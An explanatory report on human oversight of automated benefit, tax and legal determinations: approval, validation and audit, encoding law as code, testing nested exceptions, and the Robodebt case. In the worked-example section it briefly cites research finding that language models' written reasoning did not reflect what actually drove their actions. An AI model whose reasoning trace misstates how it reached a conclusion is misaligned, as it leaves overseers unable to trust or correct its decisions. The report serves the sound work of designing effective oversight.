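# Human oversight of automated legal decisions: approving outputs, validating reasoning and auditing afterwards

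## What is being overseen, and the three forms of oversight

Human oversight of automated legal decisions means that people check how software applies legal rules to individual cases. Benefit offices, tax agencies and immigration authorities use such software to decide who receives a payment, who owes money and who may stay in a country. In *Automated decision-making and good administration*, Roehl (2023) defines administrative decisions as legally binding decisions on what is lawful in a specific case for a specific person or firm. His examples include unemployment benefit, childcare benefit, building permits and parole. Similarly, a determination applies legal rules to one case and settles a person's right or duty.

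Governments automated some determinations long before language models. Roehl cites a 2002 account of Dutch systems that handled minor traffic offences and student grants without an official's involvement. Two kinds of software now do this work. A deterministic system runs on encoded rules, which are legal rules written as code or formal logic that a computer can execute, and it always gives the same output for the same inputs and rules. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses its own steps in gathering facts and applying law. The difference matters for checking results because an expert can examine a deterministic system's rules once and rely on that examination in later cases, while an agent may take different steps each time.

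A person can approve an output before it takes effect, validate an agent's reasoning against something fixed, or audit determinations that have already taken effect. Knowing where errors arise in a determination helps show which ones each form of oversight can catch.

### How a determination is made

An official who decides a claim by hand finds the law, establishes the facts, applies the rule to them, interprets the terms that call for judgement, and decides. The Queensland Ombudsman's *Good decisions resource*, a handbook for officials in that Australian state, describes this process in more detail. The official first identifies the provision that grants the power and checks that they are authorised to use it. They then establish every material fact with evidence, normally on the balance of probabilities. If evidence on a key fact is missing or out of date, the official should make further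 inquiries rather than treat an absent document as proof that the fact is false. The official interprets the legislation according to its context and purpose, applies it, exercises any discretion it leaves, and records the reasons.

The steps overlap. Officials can't tell which facts are material until they have read the rule, and they often have to go back for more evidence when the rule uses a word like "reasonable". Overseers would also benefit from the handbook's advice that officials identify the turning factor in a decision, the issue that would have to change for the decision to go the other way.

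With a deterministic system, people find the law and encode it before any claimant applies, as researchers did with the British Nationality Act in the 1980s. When a case arrives, the software applies the encoded rules to facts from a form, a caseworker's entry or another agency's database. It won't catch a wrong entry unless someone has programmed a check. For terms that call for judgement, either the programmers fix a meaning in advance or the software stops and asks an official. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, some automated systems make the decision and some recommend one, while others only display the relevant law or do part of the fact-finding by matching data.

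The Commonwealth Ombudsman is wary of automating discretionary decisions. Phrases such as "fit and proper person", "the public interest" or a plain "may" indicate that the legislature left the official a choice, including how much weight to give each circumstance. Code that fixes the result in advance can remove that choice. Australia's Administrative Review Council concluded in 2004 that systems that make decisions are generally suitable only for the parts of a decision that involve no discretion. The courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, so the Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

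An agent can do all five steps within a single case. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems and describes their usual parts. Planning breaks the task into subgoals, retrieval tools fetch statutes and cases from databases, memory carries earlier findings forward, and some designs add a second pass that looks for contradictions or gaps in the evidence. Some systems use separate agents to extract the legal theory, analyse the facts and combine the two. An agent therefore has to find the law in every case and can get it wrong each time, whereas the designers of a deterministic system find it once. A few of the surveyed systems explicitly check that a source belongs to the right jurisdiction and was in force at the right time, which suggests that finding the wrong law is a real problem.

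Liu and colleagues describe mixed designs, in which a language model works on the text and a deterministic symbolic solver applies a formalised version of the statute. Anyone who oversees a mixed design needs to know which part did which step, because a solver and a language model fail in different ways.

### A worked example

Take an invented benefit with a work condition. A claimant must work 80 hours a month. A claimant who cares for a child under six need not, unless another adult at home can provide the care. A claimant with a certificate of unfitness for work is always exempt. Give each element a letter:

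- A: the claimant works at least 80 hours a month
- B: the claimant cares for a child under six
- C: another adult at home can provide the care
- D: the claimant has a certificate of unfitness for work

The claimant meets the condition, by working enough or by exemption, when

**A or (B and not C) or D**

Suppose a claimant worked 40 hours last month, has a four-year-old, lives with another adult who can look after the child, and has a certificate. A is false. B and C are both true, which makes "B and not C" false. D is true, and only one branch has to be true, so the claimant meets the condition.

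The certificate is the turning factor. Take it away and the claim fails. Take away the other adult instead and the claimant has two independent grounds of exemption, so the result stands. Four true-or-false elements make sixteen combinations, and the claimant meets the condition in thirteen of them. The three failures all have A and D false, together with either no young child or a young child and another adult who can provide the care. (That counts combinations and says nothing about how many real claimants fall into each.)

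A deterministic system can log this case as a rule trace, a record of which rules fired on which facts: A false, B true, C true, D true, exempt under D. An agent leaves a reasoning trace, the steps it writes down on the way to its conclusion, which might be two pages of prose with citations. This trace may not accurately describe how the agent reached its conclusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which models' written reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions.

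### Four kinds of error

The correct decision for this claimant is "exempt". An office can reach a wrong refusal in several ways, and the refusal letters would look much the same to the claimant.

A **fact error** occurs when the system's facts about the case are wrong or incomplete. For example, the clinic posts the certificate but nobody scans it, and the software treats the empty field as "no certificate". With D false, the formula correctly yields a refusal, so the rules don't need repair.

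An **encoding error** is a difference between the encoded rule and the law it is meant to express. Suppose a programmer reads the exception about the other adult as covering both exemptions and writes "A or ((B or D) and not C)". The claimant now fails, because C is true. So does everyone else who works too few hours, has a certificate and lives with an adult who could look after a child, whether or not there is a child. A programmer who forgets C and writes "A or B or D" still gets the right result for this claimant, and for the right reason. That mistake changes the result only for claimants who work too few hours, have no certificate, and have both a young child and another adult at home who could provide the care, so a correct output is weak evidence that the rule is correct.

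In an **application error**, the decision-maker has the right rule and the right facts but applies the rule wrongly. An agent might quote the regulation accurately, find the certificate in the file, and still conclude that the claimant is not exempt because another adult can provide the care. Agents and people can easily make this error, but a deterministic system with correct code is unlikely to make it unless it malfunctions.

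An **interpretation error** occurs when a term that calls for judgement, such as "can provide the care", is read in a way the law does not allow. Suppose there is no certificate, and the other adult works nights and sleeps through the day. The adult's working hours are a question of fact, but whether someone with those hours "can provide the care" is a question of interpretation, and the whole claim depends on it. If the law requires real availability and an agent takes "can provide" to mean "lives at the same address", the agent has made an interpretation error. If programmers misread the term in the same way when they write the rule, the mistake is also an encoding error, which is the more useful label because the repair is a change to the code.

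A **systematic error** is an error of any of these kinds that recurs across cases because of a single cause. If the scanning contractor loses every certificate from one clinic, each loss is a fact error, and together the errors are systematic. Encoding errors in a deterministic system are almost inevitably systematic, because the code treats all claimants with the same combination of facts alike. An agent's errors may be unrelated, or they may share a cause, such as an instruction included in every case. A reviewer who sees one refusal at a time will find it hard to tell whether an error is systematic.

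### Approval, validation and audit

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This description covers systems with and without AI. It is broad, but can be narrowed by specifying when the person acts, what they examine and what they can still change.

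| Form | When the person acts | What the person looks at | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the output takes effect, case by case | The output, often with the recorded facts and sometimes a rule trace | Whether this output takes effect and, in some offices, what replaces it |
| Validation | Before the determination takes effect | The steps of an agent's reasoning, side by side with a reference | The faulty step, and with it the determination |
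| Audit | After determinations have taken effect | Records, usually for a sample of cases | Past determinations, by reopening them, and the system's handling of future cases |

A reference, in the second row, is a fixed structure such as encoded rules, a decision tree or a checklist. In the example it could be four questions, one for each letter, plus the formula. An approver of the wrongful refusal sees "condition not met" and perhaps the recorded hours. A validator checks the agent's reasoning against the four questions and notices that the agent never checked for a certificate. An auditor samples last quarter's refusals, asks the claimants for documents, and finds that several had certificates from the same clinic. The auditor can get the payments restored and the scanning fixed, but only after those claimants have gone weeks without money.

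The three forms of oversight differ in what the reviewer examines as well as in when the review happens. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes retrospective oversight from real-time and continuous oversight, and under that scheme approval and validation both count as real-time. They differ in whether the reviewer examines the reasoning, so someone who reads only the conclusion is approving it, however long they take. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect, but it also recognises human judgement at the design stage and in audits after the decision. Every later form of oversight depends on design-stage work, which includes checking the encoded rules.

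The form of oversight also depends on when a decision takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. An agent with access to the payment system can reach a conclusion and stop a payment in one run. A person who sees the case only after that is auditing it, even if the office calls the review something else.

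The powers in the last column of the table are easier to grant on paper than in practice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires that an overseer have causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. It excludes "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates factors that concern the person from those that concern the intervention. The person needs access rights, expertise, willingness to act and a correct grasp of the situation. The intervention factors are whether it is available in the circumstances and how much time, effort and delay it involves. For example, an approver who must write a two-page justification to reject a refusal has a strong reason not to do so, despite having the power.

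Each form of oversight is commonly paired with one kind of system, though other pairings are possible. Offices tend to approve the outputs of deterministic systems, because the outputs are short and someone has presumably already checked the rules. Validation suits agents, because they reach their answers differently from case to case. Audit is usual for autonomous systems, because nobody acts before the determination takes effect. But "autonomous" describes how an office runs a system, whatever its technology, so a deterministic system that sends out traffic fines unattended is autonomous and can only be audited. An official can also approve an agent's output without reading its reasoning. An office may use several forms at once, for instance by having an official approve each refusal and auditing a sample of the grants.

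### The loop terms and the scales of autonomy

Policy documents usually use different terms for these arrangements. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) collect the standard ones in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. A human **in the loop** takes an active part in the system's operating cycle. A human **on the loop** supervises and steps in only when necessary. When the human is **out of the loop**, the system runs without direct human input. The broader term human **in command** covers people who decide how the system works at a high level.

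Approval and validation put a person in the loop. Audit leaves the person out of the loop in individual cases, although the auditor still supervises the system as a whole. A supervisor who monitors determinations and can halt one is on the loop. Here, unlike with approval, an output goes through unless the supervisor stops it.

People use "human in the loop" loosely, partly because the phrase comes from several fields. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where human responses become training data. The law blog Verfassungsblog (2025) applies it to EU rules on content moderation under which staff become involved only after the automated decision. By the definitions above, this is a form of after-the-fact review.

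Chiodo and colleagues classify the setups more finely, by how much human input can change the result. In their example of a route planner, the setup is trivial monitoring if the driver can only accept or reject a single route, and endpoint action if the driver picks from several. It is involved interaction if the driver answers a series of questions and the planner revises the plan after each answer.

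Under this scheme, an approver who can only release or block an output does trivial monitoring, though most people would say that such a person is in the loop. "Trivial" is a computational term here. Blocking a wrongful refusal matters a great deal to the claimant, though it still leaves them with no determination and no payment. An approver who can substitute a different determination performs endpoint action, and a validator who can send steps back to the agent as often as needed is in involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety, but that its course is harder to predict.

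Scales of autonomy describe the same relation from the machine's side. *The Next Era of American Law Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI* (Eliot, 2020) sets out an early scale for law, with seven levels. Level 0 is work on paper, and level 1 covers word processing and online documents, where Eliot placed most legal computing of the time. Levels 2 to 5 are advanced assistance, semi-autonomous systems, autonomy within one legal domain and autonomy across all of law. Level 6 is superhuman, and Eliot called it a placeholder. The scale is now mainly of historical interest, and it never fitted determinations well. It puts knowledge-based systems for legal reasoning at level 3, which Eliot found mostly in research and pilot projects, yet the Dutch systems in Roehl's account had been deciding cases with no official involved almost two decades earlier.

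*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has a scale that is more useful to an overseer because it defines each level by the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work and can take over at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant who gives direction and can ask for changes but may be unable to take control. At level 4, the user is an approver whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs credentials or needs a signature on a consequential action. At level 5, the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off-switch. The paper treats the level as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still run with little autonomy.

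Approval corresponds roughly to their level 4. Audit resembles level 5, except that an auditor can have a determination reopened, while an observer can only shut the agent down. Validation has no level of its own. A validator might be a consultant or an approver, but neither role requires the person to compare the agent's reasoning with a reference.

That gap arises because the scale ranks how much the person does. Feng and colleagues refer only in passing to what the person can see (a displayed plan at level 4, the logs at level 5), and they leave open how to keep approval from becoming a rubber stamp. Mitchell and colleagues object that scales of this sort miss the cognitive demands of each role. An approver has to judge every decision point as an expert would, while keeping track of the agent's plan and its earlier actions. In their view, a human in the loop helps only "if the human can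 independently see into the loop". Sterz and colleagues similarly list epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation, as a condition separate from causal power.

For example, suppose two approvers review the same refusal, both at level 4 and with the same two buttons. The first sees only "40 hours worked, condition not met". The second sees the values of A, B, C and D, each linked to its source document, and has the claimant's file open. If the certificate is in the file but the system has recorded D as false, the second approver has a fair chance of noticing the error and the first has none. If the certificate never reached the office, neither screen will show it, and the error will remain until someone asks the claimant.

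## Checking the encoded rules before any case is decided

A fuller screen helps an approver catch a wrong fact, but it helps much less with a wrong rule. Suppose a programmer misreads the rule in the running example and makes the certificate of unfitness count only for claimants who care for a child under six. The software then refuses a childless claimant who worked 40 hours and holds a certificate. The approver sees accurate facts, a trace showing that every rule was applied as coded, and a result that looks like the correct refusals she sees before and after it. To spot the mistake, she would have to do the work the office bought the software to do and apply the regulation to the claim herself.

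If an encoding error makes the software wrongly refuse one claimant, it will also refuse every other claimant in the same position. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Law and Order*, where they had language models translate US tax forms into code. One model, GPT-5.5, got the refund line of the 2024 federal return wrong. About 91% of the entries on the test returns were still correct, but only 35% of the returns were correct throughout, mainly because the error affected every return with a refund.

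Oversight of a deterministic system therefore starts with its rules. Checking the refund line before the filing season would have protected all of those taxpayers at once.

### Writing law as code

Researchers have encoded legislation for about forty years. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published the British Nationality Act 1981 as a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states logical rules and the computer works out what follows. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes this work as a founding result of the field. Each rule in the program states a conclusion and the conditions that establish it. Exceptions rely on "negation as failure", under which the computer treats a statement as false when it cannot prove it true.

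Treating a blank as "no" is convenient, but it can cause errors against a claimant or in their favour. A certificate that was never scanned becomes "no certificate", and a household that nobody asked about becomes a household with no other adult, which can lead to a wrongful exemption. For every condition, the agency has to decide whether a blank means "no" or stops the case until someone makes inquiries.

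Governments took up the idea under the name Rules as Code. The OECD defines this as an official version of the rules in a form that computers can process and act on consistently, as quoted in the Digital Government Hub report *AI-Powered Rules as Code* by Kennan, Garcia Guevara and Goodman. New Zealand, France and Germany have run such programmes. At the time of the report, no US government agency published its eligibility code as open source, so outsiders could test the official encoded rules only by checking their results.

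### Linking each rule to its provision

The reviewer first checks the code against the law in both directions. They look up the provision behind each rule to find conditions that the programmers invented or misread, and they go through the regulation paragraph by paragraph to find any that nobody encoded.

Software can help link each encoded rule to its legal source. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company whose system uses a language model to write rules from legal texts. The model attaches a citation to each rule, such as a schedule and paragraph of the Nationality Act, and the system looks it up. When the model gives no valid citation, the system searches for the passage closest in meaning, and sometimes picks a neighbouring clause that doesn't support the rule. A reviewer therefore has to read the linked passages to check that they support the rules.

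Reading the comments in the code is no substitute for checking the code itself. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4, by then an old model, to translate four legal statements into a formal notation. Three of the translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule. Two of these three put the obligation on the wrong people. In one of those two, the model's comment gave the correct expectation, so a reviewer who read the comment and skimmed the code would have approved it.

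### Writing the test cases

A test case describes an imaginary claimant and gives the outcome that the law requires. Legal experts should write it, because programmers who misunderstood a provision will repeat the mistake in the test. The experts should also decide the outcome, and explain it in a sentence, before anyone runs the code.

Simpson and colleagues' own work shows why the order matters. For one set of 56 citizenship scenarios, they had a program calculate the expected answers from a formula that a solicitor had helped to formalise, and nobody checked the answers one by one. Such tests check whether the software reproduces the formula, so they would miss an error in the formula itself. For a later set of 20 scenarios, they first wrote out the reasoning for each expected answer in prose.

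A useful set of test cases includes ordinary cases, boundary cases and nested exceptions. In the benefit example, boundary cases include 79 and 80 hours, and a child who turns six halfway through the month. The rule as stated doesn't settle the birthday case, so the test writer can ask the agency's lawyers about it before it affects any parent.

Boundaries are less obvious in a formula. Han and colleagues print a model's encoding of the 2025 cap on the US deduction for state and local taxes. For most taxpayers the cap is $40,000, less 30% of income above $500,000, and never below $10,000. The calculation changes at $500,000, where the reduction begins, and again at $600,000, where the cap reaches its $10,000 minimum. A tester needs tax returns with incomes on each side of both points.

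Nested exceptions need the most care. The law in the running example is **A or (B and not C) or D**, where A is enough hours, B is having a young child, C is another adult at home who can care for the child, and D is a certificate. The programmer who made the certificate depend on having a young child wrote **A or (B and (not C or D))**. Here is how the two compare on a plausible set of tests.

| Claimant | The law requires | The wrong code gives |
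|---|---|---|
| 100 hours, no child, no certificate | Meets | Meets |
| Exactly 80 hours, no child, no certificate | Meets | Meets |
| 40 hours, no child, no certificate | Fails | Fails |
| 40 hours, child of four, no other adult able to care | Meets | Meets |
| 40 hours, child of four, other adult able to care, no certificate | Fails | Fails |
| 40 hours, child of four, other adult able to care, certificate | Meets | Meets |
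| 40 hours, no child, certificate | Meets | **Fails** |

Only the last test exposes the error. The wrong code passes the test above it, which looks more demanding because it involves both exemptions and the exception. The wrong code matches the law in fourteen of the sixteen possible combinations of the four elements. It fails only for claimants with too few hours, no young child and a certificate, who could be most of the certificate holders in a real caseload.

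A test writer can find such cases methodically by creating a pair of claimants for each element who differ only in that element and for whom the law gives different outcomes. For the certificate, both claimants are childless and have 40 hours, but only one has a certificate, and the incorrect code refuses both.

With four yes-or-no elements, a team could run all sixteen combinations, provided that a lawyer had decided the right answer to each. Thirty elements make more than a billion combinations, so large systems need a measure of what the tests miss. Programmers measure this by counting how many branches the tests run, where branches are the alternative paths that code can take at each "if". Han and colleagues repaired their programs using a small set of returns, at most two per form, which exercised about 94% of the boxes on the forms but only 44% of the branches. An agency that buys a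 system should ask what percentage of branches the tests ran, because the code for exceptions is in branches that ordinary cases never reach.

### Translating the code back into prose

A lawyer who can't read code can still check it if someone translates it into plain prose, which the lawyer then compares with the regulation. The wrong rule above would translate roughly as "a carer of a young child is exempt unless another adult can provide the care, and a carer with a certificate is exempt even then." The regulation exempts anyone with a certificate, not only carers, so the difference is easy to see. The translator should work from the code alone, because it is easy to write what the rule ought to say instead of what the code says.

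Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, automated this and added a step. A language model encodes a rule, a separate call turns the code into prose, and a third separate call encodes that prose. A solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, then checks whether the two encodings could ever give different answers. If they could, a model judges which translation went wrong and redoes it, for up to three rounds.

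A test of the procedure on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The two encodings initially agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law, and for 79% to 86% after repair. GPT-5.2 was poor at locating its errors and almost always picked the first translation as the faulty one. When Claude did only that diagnosis, agreement for GPT-5.2's encodings rose to 91% on traffic law and 95% on wildlife law.

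Agreement is evidence that an encoding is faithful, but far from proof. In an automatic comparison of the original rules with the prose versions, the meaning had changed markedly in about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. The comparison is crude, and a small human check gave a more favourable result. One of the researchers read 25 encodings without knowing the solver's result and found a detail wrong in one of the 14 that had passed and three of the 11 that had failed.

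The method also cannot detect a condition missing from the first encoding, however often it is repeated. The prose and the second encoding will lack the condition too, so the solver will find that the two encodings agree. If a programmer forgot the exception about the other adult, the encoding would pass every time, and only a person checking it against the regulation would notice the omission.

A legal team short of time can best use the automatic loop to decide what to read first. Amrollahi and colleagues found 26 rules that, for at least one model, no repair method fixed. They included exception clauses, which the model restated as positive rules and then encoded with the meaning reversed, and numerical limits that depended on another fact. The researchers encoded each rule separately, so a person always needs to check cross-references between provisions, which are very common in benefit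 law.

### Fixing the version and testing again

Once the rules pass their tests, the agency freezes them under a version number and records that number with every determination. It keeps the tests with the rules. When the law changes, the team edits the affected rules, updates the expected answers affected by the amendment, and reruns every test. If a test fails that the amendment shouldn't have affected, the edit has had a side effect. The agency keeps the old version in use for as long as it receives claims about earlier periods.

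Encoded rules need to be checked repeatedly. OpenTaxSolver, the free tax program from which Han and colleagues drew their repair returns, had 24 form programs for 2024 and 27 for 2025. A version should also specify everything else that affects the result. If a language model reads the claimant's documents before the rules run, new tests are needed when that model changes, even if the rules stay the same.

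### What language models do with nested exceptions

An agency could skip the encoding and have a language model read the regulation for every claim. Simpson and colleagues compared the two approaches on 225 scenarios covering two requirements for British citizenship, an invented statute on spacecraft crews, and an invented insurance policy modelled on clauses from the London market. The models and Aethis's engine received the same legal text and the same facts.

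The leading models made no mistakes on the citizenship scenarios. Errors appeared with the spacecraft statute, which has the same logical form as the benefit example. Pilots need 500 flight hours and a licence, but those aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. Models that failed often applied the 1,000-hour exemption only to older pilots, which is the same mistake as tying the certificate to having a child.

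In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly. The researchers ran each of the seven missed scenarios ten times and got no correct answers, so a majority vote would not have helped. In all seven, the model refused someone who qualified. When prompted to consider each exemption independently, it made only four wrongful refusals but 20 wrongful approvals.

In April the researchers repeated the tests with the same prompts and model names. Claude Opus 4.6 now got 67 of 68 right. GPT-5.4 had missed two of 58 insurance scenarios, but now got all 74 in an enlarged set right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60 on the spacecraft statute. Neither supplier had announced a change. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.3, another model in the test.

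By then the strongest models matched the engine on both of the hard sets. GPT-5.4, when set to reason before answering, also got all 20 of the harder insurance scenarios written for the study right, and three other configurations scored 18 or 19. Newer models have since appeared, so these results are a poor guide to how accurate a model would be today. The finding that models changed without notice is more durable. An agency that certified a model in March was running something different in April, so its tests were no longer valid, even if the model had improved.

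The engine's perfect score deserves little weight. All three authors work for the company that develops it, and they scored it against its own encoded rules, which a deterministic system will always reproduce. They also tested it on 949 questions from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks, using a language model to extract the facts and the engine to apply the rule. This combination answered 94.8% of the questions correctly and beat each of three models. On the six tasks the authors had picked at random, however, its lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance.

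Simpson and colleagues separate retrieval (finding the right legal texts), formalisation (turning those texts into rules) and execution (running the rules). They guarantee only execution, and acknowledge that "deterministic execution of incorrectly formalised rules produces incorrect but deterministic results." The rules may still contain encoding errors, and somebody may have missed a provision.

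### How well models write the rules

Formalisation is also the task at which language models have improved most. Experiments that Kennan and colleagues ran at Georgetown University from June 2024 to February 2025 provide a baseline. They used GPT-4o on the rules for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and Medicaid, which provides health cover to people on low incomes. The model got every income and asset limit wrong when it filled in a template of SNAP rules for three states from memory. It filled in nearly everything correctly once it could search the policy manuals. One of the remaining errors, on how long a household in Georgia stays certified, occurred because the relevant passage was missing from the document collection.

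Writing working code was harder. The team asked the model for a program that would decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia had to register for work, and tried three ways of prompting. The best result was only partly correct, and the program produced by a step-by-step method didn't run. The researchers had no test cases written by policy experts. With two of the three methods, they also struggled to tell whether the model had misread the policy or had understood it but coded it badly.

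Han and colleagues, writing in October 2026, avoid that confusion by dividing the work into small pieces. Each box on a tax form becomes a separate function. The system runs the functions on sample returns, compares every box with the expected figure, and has the model rewrite only the functions that produced wrong figures. It repeats this until every box matches on all the sample returns. The researchers then freeze the program and test it on returns that were not shown to the model or used in the repair process. Accountants wrote these returns for a separate benchmark.

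The program produced with GPT-6 got every box right on all 51 held-out returns for tax year 2024, and it was also perfect for 2025. Among models that didn't write a program, GPT-6 with web search did best, getting 66.0% of returns right. The two figures probably come from different sets of returns, since 66.0% is not a possible share of 51, but the gap is wide enough that this hardly matters.

Most of the gain came from having a strong model write a program and then testing it, and box-by-box repair contributed less than the headline result suggests. GPT-6 wrote a program that got 95% of the 2025 returns right at the first attempt, and ordinary debugging raised this to 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 85% with box-by-box repair and 95% with ordinary debugging. The held-out returns exercised only about 73% of the branches, so even a perfect score leaves the rest untested.

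The researchers also compared 50 randomly chosen boxes in Claude Opus 5.5's code with the human-written version, looking for either a proof that the two were equivalent or an input on which they differed. They proved 43 equivalent. The model had made errors in six of the other seven. In the seventh, the error was in the human-written program, which used a figure of $400,000 for widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the official instructions. A mismatch between the code and the expected answer is therefore a reason to check the law, since either could be wrong.

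Tax forms are also an easy case because the tax agency has done most of the interpretation before the model starts, by turning the statute into numbered boxes with instructions for ordinary taxpayers. Nobody has broken down the phrase "can provide the care" in this way.

### Robodebt

Code can pass every test and still be unlawful if the people who wrote the tests worked from a specification instead of the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example. The government used it between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave annual income. When people didn't supply payslips, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what they had reported at the time.

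Suppose a person earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings during 13 fortnights on benefit. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count $13,000 as unreported income for the time on benefit and calculate a debt.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and in 2020 it promised to repay about A$720 million. A royal commission set out the history in 2023.

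Averaging was an encoding error even though the software did what its designers intended. Tests based on the project's specification would all have passed. A lawyer working from the statute would surely have tested the case of a person who worked for half the year, and that test would have failed. Finding the failure helps only if someone can act on it, so whoever checks the rules needs the power to keep them out of service. In this case, the government had legal advice against the method before the scheme began.

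### Whether programmers may interpret the law

Robodebt's rule was plainly wrong, but other encodings settle questions on which lawyers could reasonably disagree. Critics object that the people doing the encoding have no authority to settle them. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver argues that a legal rule in ordinary language takes effect only when someone interprets it in a particular case. Self-executing code applies the meaning its designers assumed, without anyone interpreting the rule at that point. Even the designers' choice of on-screen questions shapes what a citizen can say. Diver contrasts legality, in which people can contest what a rule means for them, with legalism, in which they simply comply.

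Section 121 of the US tax code lets a married couple exclude up to $500,000 of the gain when they sell their home. Couples who only partly qualify get a reduced limit, calculated from one of two figures, "whichever is applicable". Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, consider a couple who sell because of the wife's job after she has lived in the house for one year. On one reading of the statute they can exclude $500,000, and on the other $375,000. A regulation settles this by adding the spouses' separate limits, which gives $375,000. A programmer working from the statute alone would have had to choose a reading, perhaps without realising it, and the finished software would not show that there had been a choice.

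One reply is that someone always has to interpret the rule. Before the software, individual officials read "can provide the care" in their own ways, seldom wrote their readings down, and treated similar claimants differently. Encoding the rule requires a single reading, which is an improvement only if the agency publishes it so that others can inspect it. A mistake in that reading also affects every claimant instead of only those in one official's caseload.

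Better tools address part of the objection. Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, requires the encoder to state which rule prevails when two might conflict. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky, who identified the problem in section 121, also used a solver to search for cases where the two readings give different amounts. This can expose an ambiguity before it affects a taxpayer. But someone has to think of both readings first, and language models have not always done so reliably. In Yadamsuren and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o detected the inconsistency with only one of three prompting strategies.

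Matthew Waddington, a Rules as Code advocate whom Diver quotes, suggests that the approach is about helping people draft and navigate legislation rather than automating legal decisions. People would still do the interpreting. This largely addresses Diver's concern, but it is no defence of software that issues refusals.

An agency that issues determinations by software can limit how much interpretation its programmers do. It can list every point where the law allows more than one reading, and record the reading chosen, the regulation or judgment that supports it, and the official who approved it. If no regulation or judgment settles the meaning of a term such as "can provide the care", the software can refer the question to an official, who can make allowance for a claimant if the other adult works nights. If the agency fixes the meaning in advance instead, that claimant will depend on someone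 reviewing the case before the refusal is sent and being free to change the result.

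## Approving a deterministic output case by case

In the running example, the claimant worked 40 hours last month, has a four-year-old and no certificate, and lives with another adult who works nights and sleeps during the day. The programmers decided that any adult at the same address "can provide the care", so the software has produced a refusal. The refusal takes effect only if an official approves it. Whether the official notices the problem depends largely on what the agency shows her and how much time she has.

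Few writers describe this job in detail. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and finds that authors often call for human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule.

### What the approver needs on the screen

| On the screen | In this case | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
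| Each input, with its source and date | "Other adult at home: yes", from a tick box on the claim form | A wrong, outdated or unsupported fact |
| Blanks that the software filled in | "Certificate: no", because the field was empty | A missing fact that the software treated as a "no" |
| The rule trace | A false, B true, C true, D false, so no exemption | The facts that decide the case |
| The wording of each provision applied | "Unless another adult at home can provide the care" | A term that calls for judgement |
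| The rule version and the period it covers | Version 12, for claims from 1 January | Rules from the wrong period |
| Material the software did not consider | A letter from the other adult's employer, which no rule used | Evidence that the form had no place for |

Designers can easily overlook the last row. Software can list the documents, free-text answers and phone notes in the file that no rule used, although it can't list facts that never reached the office.

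The approver must be able to look beyond the software's own record. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, a paper on AI agents, that if two cases leave identical records but call for different verdicts, no checker who reads only the record can be right about both. Their example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. "Certificate: no" also looks the same whether or not it is correct, and a second approver with the same screen could not tell the difference either. To find out, someone has to open the file, ring the clinic or ask the claimant.

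### The order of the checks

The approver works from the facts towards the result:

1. She checks the facts. After confirming that the record belongs to the right person and period, she starts with the turning factor, the fact that would reverse the outcome if it changed. She compares it with its source document, then does the same for the other material facts, and looks for any blank that the software read as "no".
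2. She reads the terms that call for judgement. For each one she asks what meaning the software gave it and whether that meaning fits this household. The employer's letter matters here, because an adult who is asleep all day may not be able to provide care.
3. She looks for discretion. If the provision lets the agency waive the condition in cases of hardship, for example, she considers whether to do so. Zerilli warns in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a British policy brief, that officials who simply defer to a system risk unlawfully fettering their discretion, which means closing their minds to a choice the law gave them.
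4. She looks at the result. She confirms that the outcome, amount and dates in the letter match the trace, and asks whether anything about the case is so unusual that the rule's authors may not have foreseen it.

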